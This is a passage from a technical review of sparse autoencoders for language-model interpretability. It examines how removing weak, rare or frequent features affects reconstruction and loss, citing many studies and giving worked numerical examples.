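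The almost-dead features can't directly account for much of the lost reconstruction, though, because there are only a few hundred of them, less than 1% of the dictionary. If 500 features had each fired on one token in 10,000 before truncation, together they would have supplied only 0.05 of the 128 active features on an average token. The almost-dead features more plausibly reflect a dictionary in which some features fire only weakly, alongside stronger ones. A cutoff on activation strength therefore removes weak activations from features that keep working, but it also switches off some features almost completely.

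Unlike TopK SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs kept improving as features were added in Balagansky and colleagues' test on Gemma, where L0 rose from 128 to 512. A likely reason is that BatchTopK lets some tokens use more than $k$ features and others fewer, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. A feature whose activation is below the cutoff on one token may therefore often be above it on another, so training would keep it useful.

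Replacing a fixed count with a fixed threshold made little difference, as in Gao and colleagues' test. For SAEs trained and tested at an L0 of 64, the variance explained fell from 85.8% to 85.1% for TopK and rose from 85.5% to 85.7% for BatchTopK.

### How much of the reconstruction is in the tail?

These results allow a rough estimate of how much the weaker features contribute in a TopK SAE. On Gemma, an SAE trained with 64 active features explains about 86% of the variance, and one trained with 128 should explain somewhat more. In the SAE with 128 active features, the two strongest explain 44% of the variance, about half of what all 128 explain together. The other 126 add an average of less than half a percentage point each, compared with 35 points for the strongest feature.

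Gao and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound on what the weakest of these features contribute. An SAE trained for 64 features should do at least as well as a 128-feature SAE cut down to 64, so the cost of truncation should be no smaller than the difference between the two trained SAEs. For GPT-4 and a dictionary of 131,072 features, the formula gives:

| Active features $k$ | Normalised MSE | Variance explained | Loss relative to $k = 128$ |
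|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.336 | 66.4% | – |
| 64 | 0.374 | 62.6% | 6% |
| 32 | 0.419 | 58.1% | 13% |

The weakest half of the active features accounts for at least 6% of what the SAE explains, and the weakest three quarters account for at least 13%. The true shares are probably higher, because truncated SAEs did worse than retrained ones on Gemma. The weakest half still contributes much less than half of the total, unless truncated SAEs do far worse than retrained ones.

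There is less evidence for L1-trained ReLU SAEs. The 0.08 rise in Pythia's patched loss and the shape of Gao and colleagues' curves both show that the weak half helps slightly, but neither gives its contribution as a share of variance. An L1 SAE's tail should contain many more activations near zero than a TopK SAE's, which makes each one less important. Shrinkage has the opposite effect, because removing an activation harms reconstruction more than its recorded size suggests. Which effect is larger depends on $\lambda$ and on how many activations lie just above zero.

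Removing weak activations should raise the error more per feature in JumpReLU SAEs than in L1-trained ones. Balagansky and colleagues trained some JumpReLU SAEs for comparison but didn't truncate them, so this prediction rests on the training objective, which penalizes the number of active features. With the earlier example's penalty of 0.09 per feature, every activation that an ideal encoder keeps lowers the squared error by at least 0.09, so removing the weakest 25 of 50 perpendicular features would raise it by at least 2.25. In an L1-trained SAE with $\lambda = 0.4$, removing 25 activations of 0.02 would raise it by only 0.21. Real JumpReLU encoders also keep some false activations, and removing each of those would raise the error by less than 0.09 or even reduce it.

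## Do features that rarely fire contribute anything?

Deleting a rare feature can have little effect on the average error even if it greatly increases the error on the tokens where the feature fires. The rise in average error is the feature's firing frequency times the rise in error on those tokens. Suppose a feature fires at 5 on one token in 100,000 and doesn't overlap with the leftover error. Deleting it raises the error by 25 on each token where it fires, but by only 0.00025 on average. Deleting a feature that fires at 0.1 on one token in 10, in an L1-trained SAE with $\lambda = 0.4$, raises the error by 0.05 on each token where it fires and by 0.005 on average, which is twenty times the average rise for the rare feature.

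Even a real feature can contribute little to average reconstruction error if it rarely fires. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activation vectors from known features, whose base firing rates range from 0.05% to 40% of samples. Their average strengths vary only between 4 and 5. If we ignore overlaps between features, deleting the rarest one would raise the average error by at most 1/500 as much as deleting the most common one.

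A fair test measures the damage on the tokens where the feature fires. In a model with several layers, it should also include later tokens in the same passage, because attention can carry the change to them. This takes a lot of text, because a one-in-100,000 feature fires only about 100 times in ten million tokens. Another option is to delete many rare features at once. If their effects simply add up, deleting a thousand features like the rare one above would raise the average error by 0.25, fifty times as much as deleting the common feature.

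### Deleting 60% of a dictionary

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a separate peak in the histogram of firing frequencies. These rare features did not seem interpretable, and deleting all of them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

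This is weaker evidence that rare features don't matter than it looks, because these features had little opportunity to matter. L0 is the sum of all the features' firing frequencies, so about 9,800 features that each fire on fewer than one token in 10,000 together add less than one active feature per token on average.

The one-point drop is also an average over all tokens. In a one-layer model, deleting one of these features changes only the prediction at the token where it fires. If the cluster fired on 10% of tokens, an average drop of one point would mean a drop of about ten points on those tokens. If it fired on 1% of tokens, the damage there would be about as bad as zeroing the whole layer. The one-point drop is the difference between two rounded percentages, so the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points.

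Nanda's training procedure limits the result further. Every 120 million tokens, it gave new random weights to any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. As Nanda acknowledges, this prevented the SAE from learning features that were truly that rare. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would come up about 120 times between resets, but a feature that fired only on that concept would still be reset.

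The features in the cluster also had nearly identical encoder vectors, with 97.5% of them having a cosine above 0.95 with the cluster's average. On one input, 95% of the features in the cluster fired together. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions. An SAE trained from a different random seed developed a cluster with almost the same encoder direction (a cosine of 0.96 between the two averages). Nanda therefore suspected that the direction was a real property of the language model, but he could not work out what it represented. When he forced a new SAE to keep its weights perpendicular to this direction, it formed another cluster around a different direction.

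### Are these features still dying?

A reader of Nanda's post suggested that the rare features were dying. When a useless feature fires, the L1 penalty changes its encoder so that it fires less. One encoder direction may reduce firing most over the whole dataset, and all the dying features would then converge on it. If training rules out that direction, they could converge on the next best one. The decoder is instead trained to limit the reconstruction error when the feature does fire, so decoder vectors have no reason to line up.

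Features also die more slowly as they fire less often. Training updates a feature's weights only when the feature fires, so a feature whose frequency has fallen tenfold gets a tenth as many updates. Many features could therefore have a very low frequency at the end of training only because they haven't finished dying.

The reader's best evidence is the dot product between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. If the activation vector contains a feature's decoder direction with strength $c$, the encoder computes $c$ times this dot product, ignoring the bias and interference. A feature that detects a direction and writes it back should therefore have a dot product near 1. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, the common features had values close to 1, while the ultra-rare cluster had values spread roughly evenly around zero. The reader found a similar pattern in Nanda's SAE. A feature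 with a dot product of zero does not directly measure how much of its own decoder direction is present.

Two observations fit this explanation less well. Dying features should have unusually negative encoder biases, but the rare features in Nanda's SAE did not. Dying features should also fire less and less often, but the features in the rare cluster fired more often from about 1.6 billion training tokens onwards. By the end of training, at 2 billion tokens, most of them fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000.

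Anthropic offered a more specific account in its February 2024 update. The ultra-rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a small number of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts the decoder bias before encoding, so each of these neurons gives the encoder a nearly constant, non-zero input. If ten of them each supply about 0.3 on every token, a feature with a weight of $-1$ on each has its reading lowered by about 3, which has the same effect as lowering its bias by that amount.

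Common features put similar weight on these neurons, but they also have large weights on others. The rare features have lost nearly all their weight on other neurons, so their encoder vectors look alike. This could also explain why two random seeds gave the same direction, since the neurons are part of the language model. It could also explain why the recorded biases were not especially negative, since the weights were also helping to keep the features from firing. It doesn't explain why the features fired more often late in training. Anthropic concludes that the L1 penalty was killing off features before they learned a useful direction.

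The cluster is therefore probably a collection of failed features. Since deleting it does little harm, we learn something about how often training fails, but not much about features that fire rarely because they represent something rare. Low frequency can have other artificial causes. For example, Balagansky and colleagues found that truncating an SAE after training creates almost-dead features.

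Even a useful rare feature learns slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that an isolated feature's average decoder gradient is proportional to the probability $\rho$ that it fires. Under plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, the error in its decoder vector therefore shrinks as

$$e^{-\eta \rho t}$$

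where $t$ is training time. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 needs 10,000 times as long as one that fires on one token in 10 to remove the same fraction of its error. Adam, the optimiser that most SAE training uses, reduces this disadvantage by rescaling the updates, but doesn't remove it. If frequencies are inversely proportional to rank in a dictionary of 10,000 features, the ratio between the slowest and fastest learning is at least 10,000 for plain gradient descent and still at least 100 in an idealised version of Adam.

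Vafaii and colleagues propose a rescaling that divides out the firing frequency, and they replace the SAE's encoder with a search that repeatedly adjusts the activations on each input. On *SynthSAEBench*, with one learned feature available for each of 16,384 true ones, their method detected the rarest quarter of features better than the other methods they tested. Because they also replaced the encoder, we can't attribute all of the improvement to faster learning. Even the benchmark's rarest features have a base rate of one sample in 2,000, five times the cutoff for Nanda's cluster. The experiment does show that an SAE can miss rare features in the data because of how it learns.

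### Rare features that people can interpret

Nanda's cutoff of one token in 10,000 would remove most of the live features in a very large SAE. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 12 million live features, and fewer than 300 fired on an average token, so the average live feature fired on at most one token in 40,000. Since that average is at most a quarter of Nanda's cutoff, at least about three quarters of the live features would count as ultra-rare.

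Some of the rare features in SAEs of this size have clear meanings. According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), Templeton and colleagues found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops or street intersections. Larger dictionaries captured rarer concepts, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary with about a billion features. Features for specific concepts therefore normally fire rarely.

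Muhamed and colleagues tried to capture rare concepts without a larger dictionary by fine-tuning an SAE on text from one subject, where that subject's concepts are more common. If physics makes up a thousandth of general text, a concept that appears once in a million tokens of general text, and only in physics, appears once in 1,000 tokens of physics text. When the SAE trains on physics text alone, the concept's feature therefore gets a thousand times as many updates per token, and reconstructing it counts a thousand times as much towards the average loss.

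The experiment started with an existing SAE for the language model Gemma-2b, with 16,384 features, trained on general web text. A sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers was used as a query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from the web collection. The SAE fine-tuned on this selection had a lower patched perplexity on physics papers, at the same L0, than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. With a good retrieval method, the advantage also held for physics questions and instructions written in a different format.

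To check whether the specialised SAE had learned rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues looked at the ten tokens that each feature's decoder vector promotes most strongly. These lists included more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from the SAE fine-tuned on general text, and many of those tokens were physics terms. This is indirect evidence, because a feature can promote a rare token without the model's predictions depending on that feature. The lower perplexity is more direct evidence, but it comes from the whole SAE, including its common features.

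They also changed the loss so that badly reconstructed examples count for more. For $N$ examples with losses $L_i$, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{tL_i}\right)$$

A larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst examples. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.04, while the tilted loss with $t = 2$ is about 2.71. Reducing that one example's loss to 1 lowers the average by 0.04 and the tilted loss by 1.71. Muhamed and colleagues report that training with a large tilt improved concept detection and kept perplexity comparable, although the features gave less precise control over individual concepts.

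Specialised features also helped with a task other than reconstruction. A classifier had learned to predict people's professions from biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. Deleting gender-related features makes such a classifier rely more on the profession itself. When Muhamed and colleagues used a specialised SAE to do this, accuracy on the worst-performing group improved by 12.5%. Features that a general SAE learns poorly can therefore matter a great deal for text about their subject.

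### Deleting the most frequent features instead

In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks and Mueller (2023) removed frequent features instead of rare ones. They had trained two sets of SAEs on the outputs of Pythia-70M's feed-forward blocks. In layer 3, the smaller SAE had an L0 of 175, mainly because many of its features fired very often. They deleted the 2,041 features that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, which brought L0 to just under 40. They compared the result with the larger SAE, which was trained with a heavier penalty and already had about the same L0.

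| Layer 3 SAE | Features | L0 | Loss recovered | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller SAE, intact | 8,192 | 175.3 | 90.2% | 0.018 |
| Smaller SAE, frequent features deleted | 6,151 | just under 40 | 77.9% | 0.27 |
| Larger SAE, heavier penalty | 32,768 | 39.9 | 76.5% | 0.044 |

The cut-down SAE slightly outperformed the SAE trained at that L0, despite having a higher MSE. Marks and Mueller, who had expected the cut-down SAE to recover about 72%, took this as a sign that frequent features are disproportionately good at reconstructing parts of the activation vector that the model doesn't use.

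The post originally gave MSE values that were too high. The tables were later corrected, but apparently not the 0.27, which appeared in a discussion below the post. The cut-down SAE probably had the higher MSE, because the two SAEs were compared before the correction, but the difference is likely much smaller than sixfold.

The comparison was also an easy one, because Marks and Mueller thought the larger SAE's penalty was too high and only 23% of its features in this layer were alive. The frequent features may also have been partly a training artefact. The procedure reset dead features 10,000 steps before the end, and features tend to fire very often just after a reset, so some may still have been firing unusually often when training ended.

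Deleting the frequent features lowered loss recovered by 12.3 points and more than doubled the loss that the SAE added to the model. But the deletion removed about 135 of the 175 features active on an average token, so each one accounted for only about 0.09 points. In Nanda's SAE, deleting the rare features removed less than one active feature per token and lowered loss recovered by about one point. Per activation, the rare features therefore mattered roughly ten times as much as the frequent ones. This comparison is crude, because the models differ and one of the figures is rounded, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether one counts features or activations.

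### What do very frequent features represent?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. To find out whether training creates these features by accident, they took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, identified the directions that its dense features span, and removed those directions from the model's activation vectors. A new SAE trained on what was left had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect, so the dense features seem to respond to something in the activations. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features.

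Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found dense features, some paired and some single, that track the position in a sentence or paragraph, the current topic, the first letter of the next word, and whether a word carries much meaning. A model could plausibly need this information on nearly every token.

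Another group of features may explain why deleting frequent features can worsen the MSE more than the predictions. These features reconstruct a part of the activation vector that is large but has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. In layer 25, they made up 40% of the dense features. Sun and colleagues found that removing some of their directions from the model still clearly changed the entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. The effect was much smaller when the researchers stopped the model from readjusting the overall scale of its activations. Such features can therefore affect the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens.

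Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse ones. Their threshold for a dense feature is 10%, higher than the 3.8% Marks and Mueller used for the Pythia deletion, so many of the features removed there would not count as dense.

Anthropic found a related tradeoff when it replaced the L1 penalty with one that levels off as activations grow, so that strong activations no longer shrink. The SAEs recovered more loss at the same L0, but they had many more high-frequency features, some firing on over 10% of tokens, and were much harder to interpret. Frequent features may therefore be an efficient way to reconstruct activations even when they are hard to explain.

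Dense information can also matter more than a deletion test suggests. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs for Gemma-2-2B a second, non-sparse path limited to 24 numbers per token, which reduced the number of dense features by up to 84%. Removing the part of the activation vector that the path had learned raised the model's cross-entropy 7.5-fold, while deleting the 787 sparse features most closely aligned with that part raised it only 2.9-fold.

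Deng and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs store this information redundantly, so other features still carry some of it after the deletion. The same could be true of the Pythia SAE. It recovered 77.9% without its frequent features, so those features were partly replaceable, but the model may still depend heavily on the information they represented.

### Do different SAEs find the same rare features?

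If rare features reflect real properties of the language model, they should reappear in another SAE trained on it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested something close to this by pruning the language model, setting a share of its weights to zero. They trained TopK SAEs on the original and pruned models, and counted a feature as surviving if its decoder vector had a close match in the other SAE.

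When Borobia and colleagues pruned the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Survival fell steadily from the rarest fifth to the most frequent in 11 of their 17 experimental conditions. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many computations share, while rare features depend on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disturb.

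The survival rates may instead reflect how the SAEs were initialized. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure, while SAEs from the original and a lightly pruned model shared 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as proof that the survival rates reflect the language model, but they used the same seed for both SAEs when comparing models. If both SAEs also started from the same random weights, rare features, which get the fewest updates, would stay close to their starting directions in both and would match whether or not they had learned anything.

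Surviving features did not affect the model's output more than the others did. In the unpruned Gemma 3 model, deleting a single feature gave an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the 100 best-matched features and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched. Both figures are suspiciously large for one feature. The procedure inserts the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves about 37% of the variance unexplained. If the comparison was with the language model running without the SAE, most of the 0.70 would come from this reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is deleted. That error could easily hide a real difference between the two groups.

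*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with different seeds and finds nearly the opposite. It defines a feature's energy as its average squared activation over all tokens when decoder vectors have length 1. It then matches the energy in one SAE to the energy in another so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two features is zero if they always fire in proportion to each other, and greatest if they never fire together.

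In SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the weakest features by this measure, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total difference between training runs. The strongest features, which together held 50% of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%. Training runs therefore differ most in their low-energy features. This makes it more likely that a shared starting point contributed to the high survival rates under pruning, although the two studies used different measures and models.

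The low-energy group can include features that fire often but weakly, as well as rare ones. The rare feature at the start of this section has an energy of 25/100,000 = 0.00025, and the weak but common one has 0.01/10 = 0.001, so both could fall in that group. Low-energy features may also be useful even if they differ between training runs. For example, one SAE might have separate features for two rare kinds of legal text, while another has features that divide the same text by country. The two pairs would match poorly, but deleting either pair from its SAE could do the same damage to the reconstruction of legal text.

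## Can a small average loss hide a large effect?

The Pythia test halved L0 and raised the patched loss by about 0.08, but that figure is an average over tokens. The loss could have risen by 0.08 on every token, which would multiply the probability of each correct next token by 0.92. It could also have risen by 8 on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest, which would divide the probability of the correct next token by about 3,000 on that 1%. The loss could even have fallen on most tokens, since a fall of 0.1 on 90% of tokens and a rise of 1.7 on the other 10% also average to a rise of 0.08.

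A small average loss can hide a rare feature's large effect because the feature fires on so few tokens. It can also hide the effect of a weak activation, even if the feature fires often, because the activation's exact value may matter only in certain contexts.

### How uneven is the damage?

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 L1-trained SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer. Patching one of them in raises the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. A commenter on the post described a similar experiment on one layer of GPT-2 small. Most data points had about the same loss with the SAE as without it, but a very long tail did much worse. The commenter gave no numbers, and the extra loss came from the SAE's whole reconstruction error rather than from removing weak activations. The commenter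 also suggested removing the weakest features on each data point to see whether they were noise.

Another reader found a failure that did not show in Bloom's averages. On longer texts, the patched loss for layer 1 was 6.45, compared with Bloom's 3.33. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on 128-token passages, and they worked badly at later positions. When the reader also stopped at 128 tokens, the results agreed. A removal curve measured on short passages could also fail to show damage at later positions.

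The badly affected tokens are not a random sample. Gurnee, who used Bloom's SAEs, looked for tokens on which the SAE's error changed the predictions much more than a random error of the same size. The best predictor he found was whether the same thing happened at other layers, while the token's frequency made no difference. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation vector usually predicts 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error between tokens. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so some tokens will probably still be badly affected with a bigger dictionary.

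A removal test should subtract the intact SAE's loss on each token from the loss after removal, then look for the tokens with the largest increases. Otherwise, the worst cases will mostly be tokens where the loss was already high before removal.

### Mary, John and Martha

The discussion below Bloom's post also contains a small experiment on what weaker features might do. It tested an attention head, a component that gives each earlier token a weight and takes information from the tokens according to those weights. With the original activations, the head attended to "Mary" and not to "John". The experimenter put an SAE just before the head, kept only the strongest $k$ features, and checked which name the head attended to. The top 3 features were enough for it to attend to "Mary", but when "Martha" replaced "John", it took more than 3.

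The experimenter's tentative explanation was that weak activations matter in specific cases that depend on nuance. A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose strong features that distinguish male from female names add 4 to Mary's score relative to John's, and weaker features that identify the individual name add 1.5. Mary and Martha differ only in the weaker features. If the head divides its attention between the two names, the usual softmax formula gives these weights:

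| Names | Weight on Mary, all features | Weight on Mary, weaker features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Mary and Martha | 82% | 50% |

The same removal barely affects the first choice but makes the two options in the second equally likely. If most text resembles the first case, the average loss will hardly change.

This is very weak evidence for the hypothesis, because it comes from one attention head and a couple of prompts, with no report of how many features the harder case needed. Most of Bloom's SAEs average between 25 and 71 active features per token. If the number needed rose from 3 to 6, the extra features would still be among the strongest on the token, so the result would not be evidence about the weakest half.

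The harder case may also be sensitive to any error. In the example above, the intact model prefers Mary to Martha by only 1.5, so deleting part of a strong feature could remove the preference too. To show that weak activations are special, one would have to compare removing them with another change of the same size.

### Testing pairs of inputs

A better test would use many pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct continuations. For example, "The capital of Austria is" should continue with Vienna, and "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra. For each prompt, the margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the other prompt's answer. The damage is how much this margin falls when one removes the weak activations from the intact SAE's reconstruction. The test should apply the SAE to every token of the prompt, since attention may carry the detail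 forward from the word that differs.

The pairs should vary widely in similarity, measured by the distance between their activation vectors at the SAE's layer. If weak activations carry fine distinctions, removing them should do more damage to similar pairs than to dissimilar ones. The comparison should use pairs with about the same margin before removal, because small margins are easier to reverse. It also needs the random control described earlier, matched on squared error. If the random removal does just as much damage to similar pairs, those pairs are sensitive to error in general, not to the loss of weak activations in particular.

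The results should include the mean, the median, and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of damage. The damage must be calculated for each prompt before sorting. If one prompt's loss goes from 1 to 5 and another's goes from 5 to 1, the sorted list of losses is unchanged, even though the model got much worse on the first prompt. Estimating high percentiles also takes many prompts, since only ten out of 10,000 lie above the 99.9th.

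Handwritten pairs cover only distinctions that somebody thought to test, so it would be useful to calculate the same percentiles on ordinary text and read the worst cases. If many of them involve similar names, for example, one can repeat the test on new prompts written with similar names. Without this second step, it's easy to mistake a coincidence in the worst twenty tokens for a pattern.

### Equal errors can have unequal effects

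Reporting percentiles doesn't help if the quantity being measured is a poor guide to what the model does. Squared error weights all directions equally, even though the model is more sensitive to some than to others. In Bloom's results, the SAE for layer 3 explains more of the variance than the one for layer 9 (97.0% versus 92.1%) but raises the loss more (by 0.18 versus 0.15). Layers differ in other ways too, so it would be fairer to compare errors of equal size in the same layer.

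In Gurnee's comparison, described earlier, SAE errors had 2.2 to 4.5 times the effect of random ones. Shrinkage did not explain the difference, and neither did errors building up over a passage, because the ratio was still above 2 when he replaced the activation on a single token. He also compared individual SAE errors with 500 random ones on the same token. Many SAE errors were about as harmful as the average random error, but many others were far worse. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the overall ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

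Random errors are a weak baseline because they lie mostly along directions in which real activation vectors vary little. This result therefore may not show that MSE greatly understates the harm from SAE errors.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two activation vectors from other text and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. They also did this with artificial vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both kinds of error generally affected the model about as much as the SAE's error did. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the gap varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly found that when one activation vector was moved gradually towards another, the model responded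 almost identically whether the target was a real activation or an SAE's reconstruction of it.

Deleting a weak activation therefore probably does more harm than random noise that raises MSE by the same amount, but about as much as other realistic changes of that size, at least on average.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that as they increased the length of an error from zero, the model's predictions typically changed very little at first, then roughly in proportion to the extra length. Deleting one weak activation at a time may therefore barely change the predictions, while deleting fifty together could change them noticeably.

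Second, some large errors do little harm. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activation vector tend to have high squared error but little effect on predictions. When their errors were scaled up to a length of about 50, the effect was still small, but beyond that length it rose sharply. Two real activation vectors at the layer tested are about 82 apart on average. A large rise in MSE after removing features therefore does not by itself show that the model lost anything it needed.

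### What kind of error does removal add?

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation vector. They called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In SAEs for Gemma 2, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Shrinkage can't be the main reason the error is predictable, because shrinkage alone would make the predicted error parallel to the activation vector, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

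They suspect that linear error contains features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, while nonlinear error contains fewer of them. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but fairly small.

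The more important experiment for removal tests added each part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction and measured the patched loss. Both parts reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size, though linear error perhaps reduced it slightly more than expected. This is evidence in favour of MSE, because two quite different kinds of error affected the loss about as much as their size would suggest. If removing weak activations adds a large amount of squared error, the average loss should rise too, even if much of the added error doesn't look like missing features.

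The result doesn't apply to deleting a single weak activation. Each part of the error combines many directions, and the experiment averages over many tokens, so sensitive and insensitive directions can balance out. Deleting one activation, however, changes the reconstruction in only one direction.

One could apply the same method to the contributions that a threshold removes, fitting a linear map from the activation vector to their sum. If the map predicts most of the sum, the weak activations probably approximated something dense together. Adding the prediction back would then show how much of the lost performance comes from that dense part.

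### When one direction dominates the error

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become enormous on a few tokens, often the first token of a passage. These massive activations can make a single direction, the first principal component, account for up to 99.9% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows what this does to percentage measures of reconstruction. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

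$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $U$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained. The SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total is close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

If removing weak activations from this SAE doubled the error outside the dominant direction, from 33% to 66%, the total variance explained would fall only from 99.96% to about 99.93%, so the removal would look harmless.

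The unnormalised MSE can mislead in the opposite way. If the dominant direction has a variance of 999 and all other directions together have a variance of 1, leaving 0.1% of the dominant direction's variance unexplained adds about as much squared error as losing all the other directions. Yet a small error in the dominant direction may hardly affect predictions. The paper tested GPT-2's 50 most important features one at a time. Removing only the part of each feature along the dominant direction gave increases in loss that summed to 0.055. Removing only the part outside it gave a sum of 4.713, almost as much as the 4.834 from deleting the whole features.

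The table shows the average rise in loss from deleting one of the 50 most important features, ranked with and without the features aligned with the dominant direction.

| Model | Original top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | Original effect reproduced by removing only the part outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0966 | 0.0130 | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.1101 | 0.0181 | 92.2% |
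| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0536 | 0.0064 | 87.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.0372 | 0.0248 | 105.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0180 | 0.0152 | 106.7% |

Deleting features aligned with the dominant direction causes error outside it because the parts of their decoder vectors that point elsewhere no longer cancel. Suppose the SAE reconstructs a vector of length 1 in the dominant direction, using two features that each have a cosine of 0.2 with it. If the remaining parts of their decoder vectors are exactly opposite, both features can fire at 2.5 and the unwanted parts cancel. Deleting one feature leaves the other's unwanted part uncancelled and gives a squared error of 6.25, while deleting both gives a squared error of only 1.

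A removal threshold could delete only one feature of such a pair. If one fires at 0.28 and the other at 0.32, a cutoff of 0.3 deletes the first and leaves the second uncancelled. The damage would look like evidence that the weak activation carried useful content, when it only cancelled its partner. Deleting both features would reveal this, because it would do less damage than deleting either one alone.

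This is more of a concern for TopK SAEs than for L1-trained ones. The two activations in the example sum to 5, while a single feature pointing along the dominant direction would need an activation of only 1. An L1 penalty therefore strongly favours the single feature. The Pythia removal test used an L1 penalty, and Pythia-70M is also one of the less affected models in the table.

Researchers can partly avoid these problems in a removal test by reporting the error outside the dominant direction and checking how much a few extreme tokens contribute. In one set of public SAEs for Qwen models, the percentage of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall percentage at the early and middle layers tested. Excluding the 0.8% of activation vectors with extreme lengths reduced this ratio to about 1.03.

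*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses paired sentences to test whether five features, chosen from the 50 whose deletion did the most average damage, could switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". To count as a success, the preference had to change when the sentence's subject changed, but not when only another noun did. With the original rankings by average damage, the success rate was 0% on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After excluding the features aligned with the dominant direction, the rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

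## Is it better to train with a weak penalty and cut afterwards?

There are two ways to get an SAE with about 20 active features per token. One is to train it with a penalty strong enough to bring L0 down to 20. The other is to use a weaker penalty, let L0 settle at around 100, and then keep only the 20 largest activations on each token. If the second SAE reconstructs better at the same L0, the strong penalty did more harm than removing the smaller activations.

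### The comparison at equal L0

Gao and colleagues found that training ReLU SAEs with a weak L1 penalty and then applying a cutoff is sometimes better. They credit Google DeepMind with finding this independently.

Google DeepMind trained SAEs with different L1 penalties on the neurons of a one-layer language model. It then discarded the encoders and chose the active features by gradient pursuit. At each step, this search adds the feature whose direction overlaps most with the remaining error, then adjusts the values of all the features chosen so far. The search can stop after any number of features, so it gives a curve of loss recovered against L0 for each dictionary.

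The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 had the best curve, beating the dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the search used only a few features. With 20 active features, for example, it recovered more loss than an SAE trained to use 20. Google DeepMind saw similar results at other places in the model and in larger models.

That experiment replaced the encoder, which an ordinary cut does not do. As a check, Google DeepMind also kept the original encoders of SAEs for MLP outputs and set all but the $k$ largest activations to zero, which supported the same conclusion. The team suggests training SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability, then reducing the L0.

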